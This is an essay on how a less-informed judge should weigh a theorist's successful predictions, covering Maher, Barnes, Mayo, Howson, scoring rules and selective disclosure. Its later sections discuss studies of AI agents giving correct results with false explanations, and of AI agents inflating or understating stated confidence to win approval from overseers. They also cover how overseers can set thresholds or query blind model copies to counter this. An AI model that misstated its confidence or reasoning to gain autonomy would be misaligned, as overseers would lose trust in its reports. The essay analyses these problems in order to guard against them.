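Marc Lange raised a problem for Maher by changing the coin's behaviour. If the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, the subject who merely watched seems just as likely to be right about the next toss as the one who predicted, because everyone can see the pattern. With an irregular sequence, the predictor's success suggests that something we have not noticed ties the results together, so the prediction helps a judge who cannot see the pattern for himself. Worrall's earlier paper, *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, goes further. It argues that Maher has found no scientifically significant role for the order in which theory and evidence arrive, and that Maher's account is best seen as a less well formulated version of Worrall's own.

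Maher's argument gives a judge reason to trust the predictions of a theorist who knows more than he does, but not necessarily her explanation of them. In the coin example, the hypothesis is just a list of outcomes, so someone who knows how the coin will land has a true hypothesis. A scientific theory is also meant to explain its results. Suppose the successful predictor adds that the coin is following the movements of Jupiter. After 99 correct calls, the judge should bet heavily on her hundredth, but he has little reason to believe that Jupiter influences the coin, since she may have rigged it.

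To allow for this, the judge needs to consider a kind of theorist missing from Maher's simple model, one who knows many results but is no better than chance at finding true theories. Suppose he gives a 10% chance that the theorist is of this kind, a 10% chance that her theories are reliably true, and an 80% chance that she is guessing. She then makes five correct predictions, which a guesser would manage once in 100,000 attempts. She is almost certainly not guessing, but her success was equally likely under the other two possibilities, so each now has a probability of about 50%. Another 500 successes of the same sort would not help the judge choose between them. Maher later extended his proof to methods with intermediate degrees of reliability, but the extension does not separate reliability about results from reliability about theories.

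Maher also warned that his conclusion fails if the decision to ask for a prediction depends on the outcome. For example, after a coin has been tossed 100 times, an experimenter might let a subject watch the first 99 tosses if the last was heads, but ask for 100 predictions if it was tails. Being asked for predictions then means the last toss was tails, so a subject who predicts the first 99 correctly and calls heads on the last is wrong. Maher considered such arrangements pathological and unlikely in normal science, but a theorist who looks at the results before deciding which predictions to offer has created a similar one.

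Roger White's account, from 2003, has a similar weak point. He compared a theorist to an archer whose target is the truth. When a theorist has chosen a theory that implies some known fact, White asks how this came about. She may have designed the theory to imply the fact, or her way of choosing theories may be reliably aimed at the truth. Writing "aim" for the claim that her method gives her a good chance of finding true theories, and "fit" for the claim that the theory she chose implies the fact, his argument comes to this:

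P(aim | fit, not designed to fit) > P(aim | not designed to fit)

P(aim | fit, designed to fit) = P(aim | designed to fit)

White thinks this advantage would survive even if the judge knew everything the scientific community knows, because even fully informed scientists cannot be sure how reliable their principles and instruments are.

When a theorist announces only safe consequences, her theory matches the facts because she selected the facts. By White's reasoning, she would still deserve credit for good aim, because she did not design the theory to fit them. But she is like a marksman who shoots at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the hole, so that anyone who arrives later thinks he aimed well.

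### Why someone would choose to predict

On his blog, the economist David Friedman (2008) posed a puzzle. One scientist sees the results of ten experiments, devises a theory and correctly predicts the next ten. Another devises a theory after seeing all 20. The theories disagree about the next experiment, and we have to decide which to believe. Friedman imagined every possible theory written on a slip of paper, with the slips packed in boxes and the boxes in barrels. We learn which barrel holds the true theory from the first ten results, and which box from the next ten. Both scientists have a slip from the right box, so their theories may seem equally likely to be true.

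Friedman answers that this would be correct if scientists drew slips at random, but some are better than others at finding true theories. Suppose the barrel holds 1,000 theories and the right box holds ten, one of them true. Half of all scientists have insight and always find the true theory, and the others draw at random from the theories that fit the results they have seen. A random draw from the barrel has a 1 in 100 chance of coming from the right box, so after the ten correct predictions we can be about 99% sure that the predictor has insight, and her theory is about 99% likely to be true. The theory of the scientist who saw all 20 results is 55% likely to be true, from a 50% chance of insight and a 5% chance of a lucky draw. But the two theories disagree, so at most one can be true. Once we take that into account, the predictor's theory is about 98% likely to be true and the other about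 1%.

Now suppose the predictor had secretly seen the second ten results. She could have gone straight to the right box, so her successes are no evidence of insight, and her theory, taken on its own, deserves the same 55%. The judge, who doesn't know she saw the results, gives it 99%.

A commenter on Friedman's post asked what we should think if the two scientists were the same person. The record of successful predictions would then belong to the same scientist whichever theory we chose, so we would have much less reason to prefer the earlier one. Another commenter asked who had chosen the system under study. He wrote that if the people involved were playing to win, he would reason about their game and ignore the science.

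The economists Kahn, Landsburg and Stockman (1989) study that game in *The Positive Economics of Methodology*, where a scientist can construct a theory before or after making the observations. A scientist may know more about her own ability than the public does, and this can affect whether she attempts a prediction at all. The numbers from Friedman's barrels illustrate this. Suppose a confirmed prediction earns ten times as much credit as a theory fitted afterwards, and a failed prediction earns nothing. A scientist with insight always succeeds, so she will choose to predict. A guesser would succeed once in 100 times, so he will wait for the data, because a prediction would earn him on average only a tenth as much. The judge can then learn something from a scientist's willingness to predict, before any result comes in.

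The arrangement works for any reward between one and 100 times the credit for a fitted theory, because the chance of failing deters guessers. It stops working when some scientists without insight have private access to the results, because they succeed every time, as scientists with insight do, and are just as eager to predict. Kahn and colleagues also consider how best to reward researchers when information is limited, and undisclosed knowledge of the results is a particularly awkward limit.

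### Endorsing a theory

Barnes makes the theorist's credibility part of his definition of novelty. He thinks novelty depends on a scientist's grounds for endorsing a theory, not on how she built it. In his sense, a scientist endorses a theory when she publicly gives it a probability at least as high as the judge's, and high enough that later successes would add to her reputation. A consequence of the theory is novel relative to her if her grounds for endorsing the theory include no observations that establish that consequence.

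Barnes illustrates the idea with a judge called Eva. Peter endorses a theory T without relying on any observations of its consequence N, and N turns out to be true. Alex endorses T partly because he already has observations of N. Eva learns from Peter's endorsement that he has some other reason to believe T, which may be a set of background beliefs that she doesn't share. When N proves true, it supports those beliefs, and they in turn support T. Alex's endorsement gives her no such bonus. In symbols, where the probabilities are Eva's:

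P(T | Peter endorses T without relying on N, and N is true) > P(T | Alex endorses T relying on N)

The account is attractive because it lets predictions come in degrees. The more strongly Peter endorses T, the more strongly he predicts N. It also suits a judge who has to rely on others' opinions, like a layperson reading the output of a better-informed AI.

The proof assumes, however, that Peter and Alex are what Barnes calls virtuous endorsers, whose stated probabilities fit their evidence and background beliefs. He recognises that some scientists are unvirtuous. A scientist who has just adjusted a theory to fit new data may overrate it under social pressure, and Eva can protect herself by giving more credit to predictions. But that doesn't protect her from a theorist who already knows that N is true and conceals it. The theorist can claim to be 90% sure of a theory she privately considers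 1% likely and leave her evidence for N out of her stated grounds, so Eva will mistake her for Peter.

Sincerity would not solve everything either, since a theorist who doesn't know N may still know something that makes it very likely, as the botanist does in the fungus example. If that knowledge counts as observational evidence for N, then N is not novel relative to her. This is the right verdict, but Eva cannot reach it without knowing what the botanist knows. If the knowledge doesn't count, N is novel, and its truth supports the botanist's background beliefs about oaks, which are true but have nothing to do with whether the fungus is killing the tree.

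In a passage that Douglas and Magnus quote, Barnes writes that novel success is "evidence for the credibility of the endorser" rather than direct evidence that a theory is true. So the forester should believe the botanist the next time she tells him what he will find in an oak's roots. Whether he should also believe her theory depends on whether the knowledge behind her successful predictions also led her to the theory.

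### Right answers with wrong explanations

A theorist's skill can also be a poor guide to whether her explanation is true when nobody is hiding anything. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, reports 28 runs in which AI agents worked alone on a problem in particle physics. They could use a simulation of a light detector buried in glacial ice. Fast charged particles give off light as they pass through the ice, and the agents had to find out whether the light's arrival times at a single detector can distinguish muons (heavier relatives of electrons) from electrons.

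One good way to tell muons from electrons is to measure the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. A muon travels in a straight line and produces a sharp early burst of light, followed by a thin scatter of late photons. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about ten nanoseconds, so the early share is higher for muons.

Eulig ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 five times under each of four sets of instructions, and ran two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, once under each set. He counted a run as a right answer with a wrong mechanism if the agent's method reproduced its claimed result at the distances it offered as evidence, but its explanation contradicted its own data or was stated more generally than the data allowed.

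| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| An open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| A five-step procedure, including a search for errors | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The formula for the good measure | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Background notes containing a false claim | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| All runs | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The three Claude runs on the open question made the same mistake. Each agent counted the photons in the first fifth or quarter of the time between the first photon and the last, when it should have counted those in the first nanosecond. At a distance of ten metres, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper early burst. But an electron produced about eight times as many photons, so a few very late ones were more likely. These stretched the total time, so most of the light fell in its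 first quarter. Over the first nanosecond, the share in the same data was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The agents' explanation was therefore backwards, although all three had been careful about the distances at which their measure worked.

In another run, the notes contained the false claim that electrons have the higher early share. The agent checked this against its data and rejected it, as did the other four Claude agents with the same notes. The agent then recommended a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, saying that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at ten metres, hardly more than the 6.52 for electrons. The measure did separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres, but because of the scatter of late photons, not the geometry.

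A judge who checked only the results these agents offered would have found them correct. He could reasonably have credited the agents with skill at finding differences between muons and electrons, but he would have been wrong to credit their physics too. All five Claude agents that had the formula used it properly and noticed where it became unreliable, but none of the five with the open question found the formula. Eulig concludes that, in this setting, such agents are reliable tools but unreliable scientific co-authors. The study does not show agents exploiting private knowledge, because the contradicting numbers were in data anyone could inspect and the agents devised their explanations after seeing the results.

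The study is also small. Eulig used one simulated problem, and the opposite effects of the five-step procedure on Claude and Gemini are based on seven runs. He classified the runs himself, and the Gemini models ran in different software from Claude. He claims only that the failure occurs, not that it is common.

To catch such errors, Eulig proposes using an agent's explanation to make a prediction for a setting the agent did not use to support it, and checking that prediction in the simulation. This exposed four of the seven wrong explanations. Exposing the other three required a recalculation with the good measure, which is possible only if someone already knows what that measure is. Eulig devised both checks after he had classified the runs, so their perfect score doesn't show how well they would work on new runs. A false explanation that happens to predict correctly at every distance tested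 would still pass the first check.

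## What does it mean for a prediction to be risky for the theorist?

A judge who knows less than the theorist wants to count a successful prediction in her theory's favor only if, given what the theorist knew, it might well have failed. He therefore needs a definition of risk that refers to her knowledge instead of his. The debate about novelty has produced four candidate definitions, and an example with two theorists shows how they differ.

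Oaks are dying in a wood. A botanist proposes that a root fungus that thrives in wet soil is killing them, and predicts that the oaks in a damp hollow will die before those on the dry ridge. Her theory implies this outright. The two other possible causes are drought and a beetle that breeds in damp bark. Most foresters blame drought. If they are right, the prediction has only a 2% chance of coming true, because the hollow dries out last. If the beetle is the cause, the chance is 92%.

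One botanist, the honest believer, is 90% sure of the fungus theory. She thinks that if the theory is false, drought is four times as likely as the beetle to be the cause, so her probability for the result in that case is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.2. Her overall probability for the result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. Another, the deceiver, has found the beetle in every dead tree and knows that the fungus is harmless. She puts forward the same theory and prediction, and she also gives the prediction a 92% chance of success.

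| Possible definition of a risky prediction | Honest believer | Deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the result improbable | 92%: safe | 92%: safe |
| She thinks the result improbable if her theory is false | 20%: risky | 92%: safe |
| She thinks the result improbable on the best rival theory, drought | 2%: risky | 2%: risky |
| She did not use or need the result to build the theory | Not used: risky | Not used: risky |

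Only the probability of the result if the theory is false separates the two. It gives a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 for the honest believer and 1 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.09, for the deceiver. If a forester who gave the fungus theory one chance in five could see these numbers, the believer's success should move him to about 56% and the deceiver's to about 21%. (What the deceiver knows about the beetle would settle the question, but she keeps that to herself.)

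Under this definition, an honest theorist can also make a safe prediction. Suppose a botanist is 90% sure of her theory but would expect the result with 95% probability even if the theory were wrong. Her prediction is safe, and its success should hardly change the forester's confidence in the theory.

### Why the other definitions fail

The overall probability of the result depends partly on how sure the theorist is of her theory. If the theory implies the result, she cannot think the result less probable than the theory. So if a risky prediction had to have a low overall probability, someone who is 90% sure of a theory could never make one from it. If the honest believer were 10% sure and changed nothing else, she would give the result a probability of 28%, but the test would be just as good. A high overall probability therefore doesn't show that a prediction is safe, although a low one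 does guarantee risk, because the result can't be more probable if the theory is false than it is overall.

Musgrave's account of novelty compares a theory with its best rival. Popper ultimately favoured this account too, according to a letter that Mayo mentions in *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2018). The deceiver passes this test because the best rival known to the foresters is drought, and she knows that drought is not the real alternative. One could instead use the rival she herself considers best, which is the beetle. That gives the right answer in her case because she has no doubt which rival is true. The honest believer does have doubts, and for her the two definitions give different results. Her success favours the fungus over drought by 50 to 1, but over everything else by only 5 to 1.

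Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, insists on comparing a hypothesis with more than one rival. Suppose a coin lands heads in 16 of 25 tosses (64%), and someone compares just two hypotheses, that it is fair and that it lands heads 90% of the time. The result is about 160 times more probable if the coin is fair. But that is no reason to believe the coin is fair, since a coin biased 64% towards heads would explain the tosses better than either hypothesis. In the same way, she argues, the starlight measurements of 1919 could fit Einstein's theory better than Newton's without testing the many other ways in which Einstein's theory might be false.

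The German officer made the same mistake when he considered only whether Garbo was a genuine spy or a lone fraud, and forgot that the British might control him.

Comparing a theory with everything else is hard because "everything else" includes theories that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed this out about formulas that add up the probability of a result over all the available theories. The last term in the sum stands for "none of these", and there is no obvious way to fill it in. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, showed that leaving it out makes the probabilities inconsistent.

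A theorist with wide experience can sometimes estimate how likely a result would be if her theory were false, without naming every rival theory. A botanist who has dug up hundreds of oaks and found the fungus in nine out of ten can say that she would probably find it in the next one, whatever is killing the tree. Her judge usually lacks the experience to make this estimate, which is another reason to use hers as the baseline.

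Use-novelty fails in this example because the deaths in the hollow have not happened yet, so neither botanist could have used them to build her theory. More generally, use-novelty cannot capture degrees of risk, because a theorist either used a fact or did not.

### Why her baseline sets the weight of the evidence

Suppose a theorist announces five results and all of them occur. The judge has learned that she offered these five and that they succeeded, so his likelihood ratio is a product:

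likelihood ratio = [P(she offers these five | theory true) ÷ P(she offers these five | theory false)] × [P(all five occur | theory true, she offers them) ÷ P(all five occur | theory false, she offers them)]

Assume she would have offered these five results just as readily whether the theory was true or false. The first bracket is then 1. The theory implies all five, so the numerator of the second bracket is also 1.

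Everything now depends on how often results that she picks in this way would occur if the theory were false. Suppose she gives each of them probability r in that case, and suppose she is calibrated, meaning that when her theories are false, the results to which she gave probability r occur in a share r of cases. If the five results are also independent of one another, the chance that all of them occur is r⁵, and

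likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ r⁵

| Her probability for each result if the theory is false (r) | Likelihood ratio after five successes | Probability of a theory that started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| 0.6 | 12.9 | 11.5% |
| 0.2 | 3,125 | 96.9% |

The judge's own surprise does not appear in the formula. To see why, suppose that, if the theory is false, the theorist would give half of its consequences a 95% chance and the other half a 5% chance. The judge can't tell which are which, so he gives each of them 50%. He and the theorist are both perfectly calibrated. If someone draws one consequence at random and it holds, he is right to use a likelihood ratio of 2, because his 50% is the average of her two probabilities and the draw didn't depend on what she knows. If she picks the consequence, the average no longer applies. The ratio should then be 1.05 for a success from the likely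 half and 20 for one from the unlikely half. The judge's baseline is therefore right only when she did not choose, and using it after she has chosen can give her too much or too little credit.

Economists have studied related problems, in which one party chooses what another sees. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) model an evaluator who tests a hypothesis on the most favourable of several observations. Stricter selection can help or harm the evaluator, depending on the shape of the distribution the observations come from. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues studied a similar situation in the laboratory, where an informed sender tried to influence a receiver by disclosing genuine evidence picked from a larger pool. Their subjects' behaviour confirmed the main qualitative predictions of the theory.

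The formula assumes that the successes are independent, but they often share a cause. Suppose the theorist predicts fungus in the roots of five oaks in one wood, and she knows that if her theory is false, there is a 60% chance that the whole wood has the fungus and a 40% chance that none of it does. Each prediction has r = 0.6, but if the first succeeds, the other four are certain to succeed too. The ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, instead of the 12.9 that the formula gives. In general, the number to divide by is her probability for the first result, times her probability for the second given the first, and so on, all assuming the theory is false.

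The theory may also make the predicted results probable but not certain. If it gives each of the five a 90% chance, the ratio becomes (0.9 ÷ r)⁵, which is about 7.6 when r is 0.6. When r is 0.95, the ratio is below 1, so five successes would count slightly against the theory.

### Severe tests

Mayo reaches much the same requirement from a different view of probability. For her, a hypothesis passes a severe test when the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (Mayo 2008) adds that the way the hypothesis or the data were chosen must be counted as part of the test.

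For example, suppose a researcher tests 20 independent factors that have nothing to do with a disease and reports whichever link looks significant. Any one factor chosen in advance has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Mayo calls the 5% the computed error probability and the 64% the actual one. Likewise, Ada's product of five one-in-ten chances was a computed probability, and the actual one was 1.

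Hitchcock and Sober doubted that one criterion could rule out this kind of hunting but allow measuring a desk with a ruler, where the data determine the hypothesis just as they do for the teacher's exam average. Mayo replies that they did not count the method of selecting the hypothesis as part of the test, and that hunting through 20 factors often leads to error while measuring a desk rarely does.

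Mayo therefore rejects use-novelty as a requirement. Somebody once dented her 1976 Camaro, and she found a car near the scene whose tail fin matched the dent. When the police had the driver back into her car, the fin fitted perfectly, and it had silver paint chips on it. She had used the dent to pick out the suspect and then used it again as evidence against him, which Musgrave agreed broke the rule of use-novelty. Yet few innocent cars would have passed the test.

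With five independent predictions, the theorist's severity on this account is 1 − r⁵, or about 23% when r is 0.95, 92% when r is 0.6 and 99.97% when r is 0.2. But r is the theorist's opinion, and it agrees with Mayo's probabilities, which are the frequencies with which a procedure would go wrong, only if the theorist is calibrated. Mayo's version suits a judge who can watch the same theorist work on many theories, some of which turn out false, because he can then count how often her successes misled him, whether or not he knows if she meant to.

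### Results the theorist has already observed

If the theorist has already seen a result, she gives it a probability of 1 whether or not her theory is true. The likelihood ratio is 1 and the prediction carries no risk. This is the right verdict on a botanist who digs up the roots at night and announces in the morning what the forester will find. But the same reasoning implies that Mercury's orbit gave Einstein's theory no support, since astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century. Glymour raised this objection to the whole practice of measuring evidence by changes in probability, and philosophers call it the problem of old evidence. For a theory T that implies an old result e, Bayes's theorem gives

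P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) ÷ P(e) = P(T) × 1 ÷ 1 = P(T)

so e cannot raise the probability of T. Yet physicists found Einstein's argument from Mercury so forceful that Glymour thinks the British might not have mounted the eclipse expedition of 1919 without it.

In 1984 Howson proposed to measure how strongly evidence e supports a theory by the probability the scientist would have given e had she not known it. Glymour doubted that such a probability exists. Before a coin lands there is an obvious probability of heads, but belief in Mercury's anomaly grew slowly. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890. Both had truncated an infinite series without proving that this was justified. Eric Doolittle did not confirm Newcomb's figure by another method until 1912. It isn't clear at which of these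 dates we should imagine a physicist who does not know the result.

Howson later gave up his own reply. *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson 2017) argues that the reply is inconsistent for anyone who treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, because they must give probability 1 to what they know. A proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for stating their real probabilities, would penalise them for stating anything lower. Howson preferred to treat probability as a relation between a claim and a specified body of information, which need not include everything the scientist knows. Given the rest of the physics of 1915, Mercury's excess perihelion advance was extremely improbable on classical theory. Einstein's theory gave 43 seconds of arc per century, and astronomers had measured 45, give or take 5. The likelihood ratio in favour of Einstein's theory is therefore very large,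 regardless of when anyone learned the figure.

This suggests a way to assign a baseline to a result the theorist has observed. We set aside that observation, keep everything else she knows, and ask how probable the result would be if the theory were false. For the botanist who has dug up one oak, the baseline becomes 0.9, because she still knows that nine oaks in ten carry the fungus. Howson concedes that an observation can't always be separated from the knowledge that developed around it.

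Setting the observation aside also doesn't correct for selection. Suppose a theory has ten consequences, each with an even chance of holding if the theory is false. The theorist has looked at all ten and reports five that held. With a baseline of 0.5 for each, the likelihood ratio seems to be 1 ÷ 0.5⁵ = 32. But a false theory has about a 62% chance of giving her at least five successes to report, so the ratio is really about 1 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 1.6.

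Einstein could not freely choose whether to address the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had long regarded it as a conspicuous failure of Newton's theory, so anyone proposing a new theory of gravity could expect questions about it. A known result can therefore be strong evidence if the theorist neither built the theory around it nor picked it out because it fitted.

Glymour preferred another solution to the problem of old evidence. He held that the new evidence in 1915 was the discovery that the theory implied Mercury's motion, which was already known. Garber worked this out formally by letting scientists be uncertain about what follows from their theories. Howson objects that although this discovery may have caused physicists to believe the theory, it was Mercury's motion that confirmed it. Jan Sprenger proposed setting the old evidence aside instead. Pregel (2023) objects that physicists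 became more confident in the theory at a time when they knew the evidence.

A judge can learn something from Glymour's idea without settling that dispute. Einstein knew the size of the anomaly, but he didn't know what his theory would yield until he did the calculation, and the result might not have matched. A theorist who knows all the data in her field may still take this kind of risk, provided she commits to the theory before anyone has worked out what it implies about those data.

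### What a theorist who knows a great deal can offer

Judging predictions by the theorist's own baseline puts an honest theorist at a disadvantage when she knows a lot. Even if her theory is true, she may find that she would expect almost all of its checkable consequences even without the theory. If she gives each consequence a 95% chance of occurring if the theory is false, she needs 32 independent successes to match one success at 20%, and 157 to match five such successes.

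Such a long list is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed rate. If the real rate is 99% instead of 95%, the ratio after 157 successes is about 5 instead of about 3,100. With five predictions at 20%, the same four-point error makes the real rate 24% and still leaves a ratio of more than 1,200. A few risky predictions are therefore more useful to a judge than a long run of safe ones, even when the calculated ratios are the same.

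A theorist who already expects a result can often make her prediction riskier by making it more precise. A physicist in 1915 might have expected starlight to bend near the sun whether or not Einstein was right, since Johann von Soldner had derived a bending from Newton's principles in 1801. Einstein at first predicted Soldner's amount, but the final equations of his theory, which he obtained late in 1915, doubled it to about 1.75 seconds of arc. Predicting only that the light would bend would have been fairly safe, but predicting the doubled amount was risky. Similarly, a botanist who is sure she will find fungus in an oak's roots could predict how much she will find, if her theory implies an amount that she doesn't already know from experience.

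She can also disclose everything she has observed that bears on the theory, including results that don't fit. Once she no longer chooses what to report, the judge can apply his own baseline to results that are new to him, so long as she didn't build the theory around them. If all ten consequences in the earlier example had held and she had reported all ten, the ratio would be 1,024.

The judge needs some assurance that the list is complete, because a list with omissions can look like an honest one. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses a sender who may drop observations before showing a dataset to a receiver. When datasets are large, the sender does best to drop observations until the rest look like a natural dataset from a world where the facts are more favourable. The sender must still submit enough data to meet a "burden of proof", in the paper's terms. Dropping observations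 leaves fewer to show, so a judge who knows roughly how much data a theorist must have seen has some protection.

Finally, the theorist can give her reasons. Glymour remarks that people who offer scientific arguments are trying to persuade anyone who accepts the premises, not reporting their own degrees of belief. If she explains how she arrived at the theory and which of its parts she could have adjusted, the judge can assess her explanation without knowing what she foresaw. This helps only to the extent that he can check her premises, and he may be unable to when she knows far more than he does. She would then do better to look for a question whose answer she does not know, or to let someone else choose the question.

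## How can the judge learn what the theorist expected?

To weigh a successful prediction, a judge who knows less than the theorist needs her baseline probability for the result. He can ask her for it, but her answer helps him only if she has a reason to tell the truth.

### Paying for honest forecasts

Suppose the forester pays a botanist for forecasts about his oaks, in proportion to the probability she gave to what he finds. She thinks there is a 90% chance of fungus in the next oak. If she says so, she can expect 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the full payment. If she claims to be certain, she can expect 0.9, so she has an incentive to exaggerate.

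A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster does best, on average, by stating her real probability, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a popular example, the logarithmic rule, which scores her by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. This is never above zero, so it works as a penalty. If she believes the probability of fungus is 90% and says so, her average score is −0.33. Saying 99% lowers it to −0.47, because the penalty is severe in the one case in ten where there is no fungus, and saying 50% lowers it to −0.69. The Brier score, which is also strictly proper, penalises her by the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

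Such a rule could determine a human forecaster's payment or an AI system's reward in training. The guarantee of honesty assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule that is proper for such a forecaster need not be proper for one who dislikes risk. A cautious botanist might say 80% to reduce the penalty if she is wrong.

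### What happens when she also wants to be believed

A theorist has a stronger reason to misreport, because the judge will use her forecast to decide how far to believe her. Boutilier imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. If the forecaster is related to the hall's owner, he may exaggerate the chance of rain even though a proper scoring rule pays him for accuracy. A theorist gains instead by understating how likely the result would be without her theory, because a lower probability makes the theory's success count more in her favor.

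We can calculate how far she will go. Take a theorist who knows that her theory is false, like the botanist who had found the beetle in every dead tree. Her baseline is then simply her probability p for the result, but she states q. If the result occurs, the judge credits her with a likelihood ratio of 1/q, and we can suppose that this is worth log(1/q) to her. She also receives w times the logarithmic score, where w says how much she cares about the forecast score compared with being believed. Her total is:

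if the result occurs: log(1/q) + w log q

if it does not: w log(1 − q)

The result occurs with probability p, so on average she gets

p(w − 1) log q + w(1 − p) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives p(w − 1)/q = w(1 − p)/(1 − q), and therefore, for w above 1,

q = p(w − 1) ÷ (w − p)

The theorist states her real odds on the result multiplied by (w − 1)/w. This halves them at w = 2 and divides them by six at w = 1.2. If w is 1 or less, being believed matters at least as much to her as the forecast score, and she states the lowest odds the judge will accept.

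| Her real probability for each of five results | Correct ratio after five successes | w = 1.2 | w = 2 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.3 | She states 0.76; ratio 3.9 | She states 0.90; ratio 1.6 | She states 0.94; ratio 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 12.9 | She states 0.20; ratio 3,125 | She states 0.43; ratio 69 | She states 0.57; ratio 16 |

A theorist whose predictions are very safe gains little by understating her probabilities. If a false theory would pass each of five tests with probability 0.95, a judge who gave her theory 1% should move to 1.3% after it passes them all. At w = 1.2 he moves to 3.8%. If the real probability is 0.6, he should move to 11.5%, but the same incentive takes him to about 97%. A false theory would pass all five of these riskier tests about 8% of the time, but her stated numbers imply about 3 times in 10,000.

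If the judge knew w, he could undo the distortion by multiplying the odds she states by w/(w − 1). But w depends on how much she wants to be believed, which may be as private as the baseline. Boutilier's remedy requires the same knowledge. The judge pays her compensation that, added to what she gains from his decision, forms a proper scoring rule. Here he would subtract log(1/q) from her score after each success, leaving only the logarithmic score. Boutilier shows that a judge who knows her interest only roughly can still bound how far she will misreport, and that this bound shrinks if the combined rule punishes errors more steeply.

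The judge can also allow for the theorist's misreporting in advance. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an overseer who lets an AI agent act only if it reports a high enough chance of success. They prove that the overseer's best approval rule always gives the agent a reason to misreport, but that the overseer can predict the distortion and adjust the threshold to compensate. The same reasoning applies to baselines, except that the theorist gains by reporting a number that is too low. Suppose the judge wants to accept only predictions with a real baseline of 0.3 or less. He scores forecasts by the Brier rule, under which understating by an amount d worsens the theorist's expected score by d², and acceptance is worth 0.04 to her on that scale.

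The judge should then accept only stated baselines of 0.1 or less. A theorist whose real baseline is exactly 0.3 would lose 0.2² = 0.04 by stating 0.1, which cancels what she gains from acceptance. With a real baseline of 0.35 she would lose more than she gains, and with 0.25 she would understate it and pass. The judge therefore learns only that the baseline of a prediction that passes is no higher than 0.3. Five independent successes with such predictions still give him a ratio of at least 1 ÷ 0.3⁵, or about 410. If acceptance were worth more than 0.09 to her, no bar would work, because a theorist with a baseline slightly above 0.3 would profit even by stating 0.

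A judge needs many forecasts to detect that a theorist is overstating her confidence. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) calculate how much an AI agent will inflate its stated confidence when people let it act alone if it seems confident enough. Under the Brier score, the inflation is about half the ratio of the weight on acting alone to the weight on accuracy. If acting alone counts a fifth as much as accuracy, the agent overstates its confidence by about 0.1. Detecting an inflation half as large takes at least four times as many observations. They also tested their predictions in 540 configurations, by choosing the best of several model answers, and report that the results strongly confirmed all five of their hypotheses.

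All this assumes that an outcome can be used to score the baseline, which is true only if the theory is false. In general the judge can score the theorist's overall probability for the result, but not her probability for it in a world where her theory is false, because he does not know which world he is in. For a theory that implies the result, the two numbers are related by

baseline = (P(result) − P(theory)) ÷ (1 − P(theory))

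Both botanists gave a 92% probability to the oaks in the damp hollow dying first. The honest believer also gave her theory 90%, so her baseline is (0.92 − 0.90) ÷ 0.10 = 0.2. The deceiver privately gave the theory a probability near zero, so her baseline is about 0.92. But if she claims to be 90% sure of the theory, the forester calculates 0.2 for her too. Her forecast of the deaths was sincere and will score well, and the forester can't detect the false claim from the deaths, because the beetle would kill the same trees first.

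### Asking a copy that has not heard the theory

Alternatively, the judge can ask someone with nothing to gain from the answer. Lovén and colleagues give this separation of roles as one of two ways out of their dilemma. In human science, it is hard to find someone who knows everything the theorist knows but has not heard her theory. If the theorist is an AI system, the judge can start another copy of the same model, give it everything the first one had read and observed, and ask how probable the result is. The answer is a blind forecast, a probability from a forecaster who has not been told which theory the result would support.

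A blind forecast is an overall probability, not a baseline. If the theory implies the result, the blind forecast is at least as high as the baseline, so a judge who uses the forecast as the baseline may give the theorist too little credit but not too much. In the oak example, copies of the honest believer and the deceiver would both answer 92%, so neither success would count for much.

To be fair to the honest believer, the judge can ask the copy for the probability of each of several causes, and of the result under each, without saying which cause anyone has proposed. The believer's copy would give the fungus 90%, drought 8% and the beetle 2%. If the forester left out the fungus, he would get the believer's baseline of 0.2 again. The deceiver's copy would name the beetle with near certainty, which gives 0.92, and the forester would also learn what is killing his trees.

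Copies of one model share its mistakes, so averaging their answers does not remove them. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance to a kind of result that in fact occurs 60% of the time. The theorist may sincerely think her predictions are risky, and a thousand copies of the model would agree with her. After five successes, the forester would use a ratio of 3,125 when he should use 12.9. Forecasts from models with different training can reveal some of these errors, although models that learned from much the same text may share them.

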